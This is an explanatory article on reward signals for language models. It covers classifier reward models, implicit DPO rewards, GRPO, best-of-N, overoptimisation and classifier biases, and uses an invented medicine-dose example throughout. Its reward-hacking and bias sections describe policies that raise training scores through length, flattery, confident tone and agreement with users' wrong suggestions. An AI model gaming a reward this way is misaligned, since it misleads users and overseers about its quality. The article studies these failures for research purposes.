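# Reward signals for language models: classifier, implicit, process, generative and rubric scoring compared

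## What a reward signal is for

A reward signal is a number that expresses how good a language model's response to a prompt is. Developers use it to train models, pick the best of several responses, and compare models. The number can come from a second model that outputs it directly, from a ratio of probabilities, from a written verdict, or from a list of criteria that a judge ticks off. These methods often score the same response differently because they measure different things, and training a model to raise one score can lower another.

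### From next-token prediction to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and reward, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies the term to language models. The situation is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the text with that token added. "Policy" therefore means the language model being trained, or the one whose responses are scored. Because tokens are drawn at random, one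 prompt can yield many different responses, and some will be better than others.

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and an executive order and to produce scraps of web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, called post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

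Post-training usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses token by token. This teaches the question-and-answer format, but somebody has to supply each example, and the method can't directly show the model a bad response. A reward signal scores the response as a whole, so training can discourage bad responses as well as encourage good ones. Scores are also easier to obtain than good example responses because, as Lambert observes, it is far easier for both people and AI systems to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

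For some tasks, a short program can compute the score by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a calculation with a known answer. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these checkers typically need problems with an accessible answer, and that many give feedback only at the end of a solution. Most chatbot requests have no answer key. Nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a tactful email, so developers build a substitute measure, or proxy, and train on that.

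### Preference data and a running example

Proxies are most often trained on preference data. Each record contains a prompt and two responses, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach many later models followed, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs. A language model can also do the labelling, which makes the data cheaper and trains the proxy to match that model's judgments.

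Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the other response in the pair, not necessarily correct. Both responses may be wrong. The choices are also noisy, and Lambert reproduces a pair from an early ChatGPT model whose two responses barely differ in content.

A pair of responses to the following question will serve as an example throughout. A child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight. The medicine is a liquid with 120 mg in every 5 ml. How many millilitres should the parent give? The child needs 12 × 15 = 180 mg, which is 1.5 times 120 mg, so the correct answer is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 ml.

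- Response A is terse and right. It gives 180 mg and 7.5 ml, and no advice.
- Response B is long and friendly. It shows its working, explains how to space the doses and describes when to seek medical help. But it divides 180 by 120 as 1.6, and tells the parent to give 8 ml.

Response B's dose contains 192 mg, about 7% too much. The question, both responses, and all scores given to A and B in later sections are invented for illustration.

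A labeller who checks the division will probably choose A, but one who reads quickly may well choose B because it is warm and gives useful advice. The dataset records either choice in the same form, without the reason for it.

### Three uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward signal scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

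$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *r* the reward and *π* the policy. The reference model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved away from those of the reference model, and *β* sets the price of moving. With a high *β* the policy stays close to its starting point; with a low one it has more freedom to chase reward.

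*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this job. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in that work, and the reward signal scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which applies to every token in it. Training makes those tokens more probable if the response scored above average and less probable if it scored below. Suppose four responses to the dose question score 8, 6, 6 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that model.

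Adding ten points to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, so a signal can score every response far too high and still train a policy well. If all responses in a group score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because of the division by the group's standard deviation, scores of 6.02, 6.00, 6.00 and 5.98 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. In a group of near-ties, small random errors in the signal therefore affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would. Some researchers leave the division out. Lambert reports their objection that it gives extra weight to questions the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, though the latter may be the hard cases from which it has most to learn.

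Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses, the signal scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winners, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, which commonly uses 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The simplest alternative to best-of-N is majority voting, which needs no reward signal and returns the most frequent final answer. Liu and colleagues note that it fails when the policy gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen responses to the dose question say 8 ml and one gives the correct answer, 7.5 ml. A majority vote returns 8 ml. Best-of-16 can select the correct response if the signal is sensitive to arithmetic, but with a signal that rewards warmth it will select one of the fifteen wrong ones.

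The third use is evaluation. Two models answer the same prompts, and the evaluator compares their average scores or counts how often each wins. Nothing is optimised, but averaging requires scores to be comparable across prompts, so a 7 on a medical question should mean about the same as a 7 on a poem. GRPO and best-of-N don't have this requirement because they compare responses to a single prompt.

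### Reward hacking

When a reward signal is a proxy, a model can raise its training score without the improvement that the score was meant to track. This is called reward hacking, and related terms include reward gaming, specification gaming and reward over-optimisation. Some definitions are narrower. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

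Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to compression. People want many things from a response, but the proxy reduces them to one number, so responses as different as a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Early in training, higher scores usually go with better responses. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the data used to build the proxy, where superficial features such as length, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user come to dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

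Each source of reward has a different weakness. Human preferences reward whatever labellers tended to approve of, whether or not it deserved approval. A model trained with an AI judge can inherit the judge's blind spots. A checker that looks only at final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

Suppose a signal favours response B over response A for its length and friendliness. Under GRPO, the policy will produce more responses like B. The average training score will climb steadily even if the share of correct doses stays flat or falls, so the training curve alone cannot reveal the problem. The KL penalty slows the drift, but it penalises good and bad changes alike. Best-of-N has a milder form of the same problem, since a larger N raises the chance of finding a response whose score is too high for its quality.

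Detecting reward hacking requires a second measurement besides the reward. Ideally it would measure true quality, but nobody can observe that directly for open-ended tasks, so researchers substitute the scores of a reference judge, a stronger evaluator kept out of training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for the training judgements and the larger GPT-5 for most of the measurement. A reference judge also makes errors, and any it shares with the training signal will stay hidden.

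### Four questions that a score may answer

"How good is this response?" is too vague to compute, so a reward signal measures something narrower, usually one of four things: which response people prefer, whether the final answer is correct, whether each step of the reasoning is sound, or whether the response meets a set of stated requirements. The dose example shows how these differ, with the requirements being a correct dose, advice on spacing and advice on when to seek help.

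| Question | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer it? | Yes, if they check the arithmetic | Quite possibly, if they do not |
| Is the final answer correct? | Yes, 7.5 ml | No, 8 ml |
| Is each step sound? | Yes, though it shows few | No: 180 ÷ 120 is not 1.6 |
| Does it meet the requirements? | One of three | Two of three |

Simply counting the requirements each answer meets ranks the answer with the wrong dose above the one with the right dose. Giving the dose more weight than the advice would reverse the ranking, so which answer ranks higher depends on the weights someone chooses.

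Correctness and soundness can also diverge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches a correct answer by a flawed route. Conversely, a step can be logically valid without advancing the solution. Whichever of the four questions is asked, a response with A's dose and B's explanation and advice would beat both A and B, so a good signal should rank it first.

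### The five families and their names

Five families of reward signal are in common use.

- A classifier reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives one number per response; papers also call it a scalar, explicit or discriminative reward model, or just a reward model.
- An implicit reward is a score computed from how much more likely a response is under a trained model than under its reference model; the name DPO reward comes from direct preference optimisation, the training method that made it familiar.
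- A process reward model scores each step of a solution, where an outcome reward model scores only the whole; older papers say process-supervised reward model.
- A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning first; papers also say generative reward model or LLM-as-a-judge.
- A rubric reward is a score built from separate verdicts on written criteria for the given prompt; some papers speak of checklists.

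Reward models in the same family can measure different things, depending on their training data. A classifier reward model trained on human preferences tracks approval, while the same architecture trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions tracks correctness. Models from different families can also be very similar. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that explicit and implicit reward models can share the same data, loss function and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward.

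The families also overlap, because some are named for what is scored and others for how the score is produced. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides these models into discriminative, generative and implicit kinds, so a process reward model may be a classifier, a judge or a ratio of probabilities. Rubric rewards usually need a judge too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own weighted criteria, a language model decides whether the response meets each one, and GRPO trains the policy on the combined score.

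"Verifier" is the least consistently used term. Liu and colleagues use it for reward models in general, while in rubric work it often means the language model that decides whether each criterion is met. "Verifiable reward" usually refers to a rule-based check, such as a unit test.

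## Scoring with a classifier reward model

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and its last layer converts these into token probabilities. OpenAI built the classifier reward model for InstructGPT by replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and the design has changed little since.

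### From hidden state to reward

The prompt and the complete response go through the network together, once. Software takes the hidden state *h* at the last token of the response. The new layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$$

Classifier reward models usually compute the score from the hidden state at the last token because, in a network that processes text from left to right, only that state depends on the whole response.

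Annotators supply choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a wider gap moves it towards 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier scores two responses to the dose question, giving A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 2.0. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so B has a 69% chance of being preferred.

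Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the labeller chose B, the loss for this pair is 0.37. If the labeller chose A, it is 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each reward equals the probability the classifier gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 0.69 if the labeller chose A. Pairs that the classifier already ranks confidently and correctly therefore change it very little. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

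### Scores without a fixed zero

Adding 5 to both rewards in the example gives A 6.2 and B 7.0. The gap is still 0.8, so B's chance is still 0.69 and the loss doesn't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, in general, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Preference pairs therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant, which may differ between prompts.

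The constant does not affect GRPO or best-of-N. For such uses, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. The constant matters when someone keeps the best 30% of a dataset that spans many prompts, or averages rewards to compare two policies. A reward is also not the probability that an answer is correct, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) argues against using the raw scores for this reason.

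Subtracting each prompt's average reward before selecting responses can lower the quality of those selected. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six classifiers, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The classifiers scored 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the researchers kept the top 30%. With raw rewards, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. After the subtraction, the average fell for all six classifiers, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because some prompts had better responses than others and the subtraction removed that difference from the rewards.

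Raw rewards carry some information across prompts, though the pairwise loss doesn't guarantee this. The scale also shifts between datasets. For five of the six classifiers, a cut-off that kept 30% of one half of the data kept 46% to 60% of a second dataset. Extra supervision helped. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched classifiers with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the classifier with this target selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the one without it, even though its pairwise accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%).

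### What the reward measures

If 100 labellers compare A and B, and 69 choose B because they do not check the division, the gap that best fits their votes is log(69/31), or 0.8, the same as in the example. A classifier that fits these votes perfectly will still score the wrong dose higher. Its reward reflects the labellers' pooled choices, along with some values inherited from the base model.

Pooling also hides disagreement. Suppose three labellers rank responses X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that rewards matching the choices exist if and only if the log-odds around every such cycle add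 up to zero.

A shared preference for a familiar format passes that test. The same paper shows that rewards can represent this preference perfectly, and that it reverses the ranking of a pair whenever the difference in format outweighs the difference in what the annotators were attending to. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence that the annotators looked beyond surface features.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced such biases from the training data to the classifiers and found that they grew stronger. In a sample of 2,500 response pairs from data used to train four popular classifiers, annotators had chosen the response formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the response heavy in jargon 54.4% of the time when the other was not. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite responses, creating pairs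 that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On these pairs, the feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the classifier's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the classifiers' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

### Persistent biases in leading classifiers

Developers have known for years about the bias toward longer responses and have tried to filter it out of their data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked how well that worked by testing five classifiers. Four were recent, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and one was an older classifier based on the DeBERTa network.

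Their length test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems much like the dose question. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They counted how often each classifier scored the correct solution above the wrong one. Padding the correct solution should not change that count.

| Classifier | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded, after correction |
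|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older classifier mostly rewarded longer text, and did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. The four recent classifiers, whose developers curated the training data against verbosity, often score a correct but wordy solution below a shorter wrong one.

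The other tests also found faults in all five:

- **Uncertainty.** Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the rate at which it beat a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points.
- **Position.** The order in which a question listed its options changed the rewards. DeBERTa favoured the last option, the other four the first.
- **Sycophancy.** The researchers took questions that a classifier ranked correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The classifiers then rewarded agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.
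- **Model style.** Rewards rose or fell with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for one pairing of classifier and language model.

Their correction needs no retraining. To remove the length bias, they average the hidden states of the padded solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* in the space of hidden states that stands for wordiness. Before the last layer computes the reward, they delete the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

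$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This removed much of the length bias, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's score in the table falls because it had done well on padded solutions only by favoring longer answers. The same method reduced the average penalty for hedging from between 9 and 31 points to less than 4 points in either direction, and reduced position bias in some of the classifiers. With the length, position and uncertainty corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

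Sycophancy was harder to correct. On one set of questions, the correction cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the classifier had ranked wrongly on its own, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The same direction encodes both undue and useful agreement, so deleting it reduces both. Fein and colleagues group model style with sycophancy because style is entangled with content. Most of their tests used questions with checkable answers, and they tried the length correction in best-of-N selection but did not train a policy with it.

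### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward hacking develops as optimisation continues, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge instead of annotators. They trained smaller classifiers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses that this model had labelled. They then optimised against each small classifier, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the scores from both that classifier and the reference model.

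The training score kept rising. The reference score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas describe the gain in the reference score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *α* sets how fast quality improves at the start, and *β* sets how fast that improvement erodes. Each method has its own values for both. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger classifiers had a smaller *β*, so the peak came later and was higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

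They give two main reasons why the gain slows and then reverses. The first is noise, because choosing the response with the highest reward partly means choosing the one with the largest error in its favour. Under simple assumptions, noise alone would slow the gain without reversing it. They attribute most of the fall to the second reason, which is that the policy drifts away from the kinds of response in the training data. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

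In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the reference score at a given KL distance. It acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at nearly the same distance. The measured gap does not include any difference between the reference judge and what people want.

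### How far more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found that classifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and that more data helped beyond that point. Four passes over the same data brought no gain, while four times as much data did. They found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain in the reference score grows roughly as

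$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The argument makes the simplifying assumption that response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The best of *m* random draws then lies about *σ*√(2 log *m*) above the average. A dataset of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and carries no information about any others, so no method's expected gain can exceed that from picking the best of those responses. Similarly, a policy whose divergence stays within *K* can do about as well as picking the best of *e*<sup>*K*</sup> draws. The tighter of these two limits determines the maximum gain.

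To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge and trained classifiers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each classifier, they found the peak reference score over best-of-N selections on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest classifiers, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Log *M* explained almost as much (99.0%), but it fit significantly worse than √log *M* for the two larger sizes. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

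Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4. The formula also suggests that the optimisation limit *K* should grow in step with log *M*, since a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. It predicts the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it. The experiments covered best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses, so they don't show whether the law holds for a policy in actual training, or with human annotators.

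### Cost, speed and consistency

Classifiers remain in wide use largely because they need little compute. A judge that reasons in writing must generate hundreds of tokens before its verdict, whereas a classifier needs a single pass. In one of the earlier comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, a classifier took 18.7 seconds per 1,000 samples and a generative judge took 92.5. The gap widens when the judge reasons at length. *Think Twice* (2025) timed a 7-billion-parameter classifier at 0.015 seconds per item and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 9.5 seconds on the same hardware. At those rates, scoring 64 items one after another takes about a second with the classifier and ten minutes with the judge. The reasoning judge was more accurate, averaging 82.6% across benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best classifier in that comparison.

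Classifier rewards are also repeatable, because the model draws no random tokens. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three classifiers on a different type of GPU and at a different numerical precision, the new rewards correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. They also averaged ten sampled ratings per response from each of two commercial judges, and the averages still tied on 27% and 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. A classifier's rewards are finely graded and seldom tie, so they can nearly always separate the responses in a group, although a small difference may be only error.

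Agnihotri and Kapoor describe Bradley–Terry classifiers as still the default among reward models that output a single number, but note that DeepSeek replaced such models with a rubric-guided generative judge for DeepSeek-V4. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the speed of a classifier by training one model to give a verdict in its first token and write out its reasoning only when confidence measures indicate that it is needed. This cut token use by 22.5%.

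## Reading an implicit reward from a model trained on preferences

An implicit reward uses only the token probabilities of a trained policy and its reference model, so it doesn't need the extra output layer of a classifier reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived this reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* while looking for a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. The reward is a by-product of their method, DPO, which became popular for training policies. Anyone who has both models can use them to score responses.

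### From the penalised objective to a log ratio

The derivation starts from the usual reinforcement learning objective, reward minus *β* times the KL divergence. For any reward *r*, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(*r*/*β*), then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If *β* is 0.1 and one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by *e*³, or about 20.

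Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting the policy in training, *π*, in place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss:

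$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss for classifier reward models, with the classifier's output replaced by the implicit reward, which is *β* times a log ratio. Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

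They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model equals *β* times the log ratio of some policy to the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio form therefore excludes nothing that preference data could support. An implicit reward of zero means that the trained model and the reference model give the response the same probability, which is little evidence of its quality. Implicit rewards also cannot be compared across prompts, because they omit the prompt-dependent term, *β* log *Z*(*x*), which is larger for prompts to which the reference model already writes high-reward responses.

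### Length and the dose question

To score a response, software runs the prompt and response through each model once. At every position it reads off the log probability of the token that actually comes next. It subtracts the reference model's figure from the policy's, adds up the differences over the whole response and multiplies the sum by *β*. Suppose this gives the following results for the two answers to the dose question, with a *β* of 0.1:

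| | Response A (7.5 ml) | Response B (8 ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 100 |
| Log ratio, summed | 2 | 5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Log ratio per token | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Preference training has made A about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model (*e*²) and B about 148 times as likely (*e*⁵). B therefore gets the higher reward, and the gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that a labeller prefers B. A has the higher reward per token, but B has five times as many tokens, so its smaller increases in probability add up to a larger total.

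*RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark for reward models, still scores DPO models by the summed log ratio, which can favour longer responses. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked this sum in each of 32 solutions that one reasoning model wrote to one competition maths problem. In every solution, the sum rose as the number of tokens grew, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher rewards. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than right ones, so *LaSeR* concludes that the sum does not reliably show which solution is better.

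Many developers now divide the log ratio by response length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a DPO loss that uses the mean log ratio per token, so a difference in length alone does not create a difference in reward. Its *β* is 5, far above the 0.1 in the example, because it multiplies a much smaller quantity. With a per-token *β* of 5, A would score 0.50 and B 0.25. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes per-token from per-response coefficients.

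Dividing by length has drawbacks. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding it to a variant of DPO significantly lowered results on two chatbot benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the policy maximising its average reward per token at the expense of the total. These benchmarks measure the policy's quality as a chatbot, not the accuracy of its implicit reward. If the division is done only at scoring time, the averages may not match the preference labels, because standard DPO fits the summed rewards to those labels.

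Correcting for length can also push a policy towards a different shortcut. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a classifier's reward and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Its responses became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The experiment used a classifier, but the paper's analysis also covers implicit rewards. It recommends checking any such correction on responses from the optimised policy, because a fixed test set cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or replaced it with another.

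### The choice of reference model

The reference model's probability is the denominator of the ratio, so replacing the reference model can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second reference model has already learned to write friendly medical advice and gives B a log probability 4 points higher than the first did. B's log ratio falls from 5 to 1, and its reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If A's reward stays at 0.2, A now ranks above B, even though the responses and the policy are the same.

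Rafailov and colleagues' reference model was the instruction-tuned model from which DPO training starts. When the model that wrote a dataset's responses was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the source of the data. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that using a stronger model as the reference sometimes produced a better policy, but only when the two models were suitably paired. A 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model improved most with Llama 3 70B as its reference and did not improve with a Mistral model.

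When the reference model is not available at scoring time, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1, so the score depends only on the policy's probability. This favors short responses, because a response's probability shrinks with each token. If the policy's log probability averages −1 per token for both responses, the total is −20 for A's 20 tokens and −100 for B's 100 tokens, so A scores higher only because it is shorter.

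*RM-Bench* (2024) measured how much this reduces accuracy. It pairs better and worse responses in three styles, from concise to long with formatting, so that style alone does not reveal which response is better. It compared classifiers and DPO models trained on the same four preference datasets. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | DPO without reference | Classifier | DPO with reference |
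|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 60.1% | 62.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 57.5% |

The implicit reward beat the classifier on all four datasets when it was calculated with the reference model. Without the reference model, it came last on all four and did worse than guessing on two. These results are the main evidence in favour of implicit rewards, though they come from one family of models and no score is far above chance.

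### A policy can disagree with its own reward

The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so it can be higher for one response while the policy is still more likely to write the other. Suppose a labeller preferred A to B, but the reference model is about 400 times as likely to write B, a log-probability difference of 6. Training reduces the difference to 1. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is higher for A by 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 0.5, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write B as A.

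Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The optimal policy prefers the chosen response only if the true reward gap, divided by *β*, exceeds the reference model's preference for the rejected response. In the example, A's true reward would have to exceed B's by more than 0.6. They also point out that DPO's training steps shrink as the implicit gap widens, so training can stall while the policy still prefers the rejected response.

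Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives in such cases, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them, the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the penalised reward, whichever response it makes more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also leave the rejected response more likely, as a trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their proposed fix, constrained preference optimisation, adds a constraint that pushes the policy to give the chosen response the higher probability.

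The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so log ratios of −3 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one give the same loss as 5 and 0, even though in the first case the chosen response has become 20 times less likely. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement because the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, close to its value under the original model. Displacement does not change which response in the pair has the higher implicit reward, but it means that a negative reward is not a sign of a bad response.

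### Early comparisons with classifiers

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, gave the first broad hint that implicit rewards might be weaker than classifiers. On older human preference datasets, five DPO models of about 7 billion parameters scored between 47.7 and 53.5, while five classifiers of similar size scored between 71.7 and 75.3. But the models had different training data, so the type of reward was not the only possible cause of the gap.

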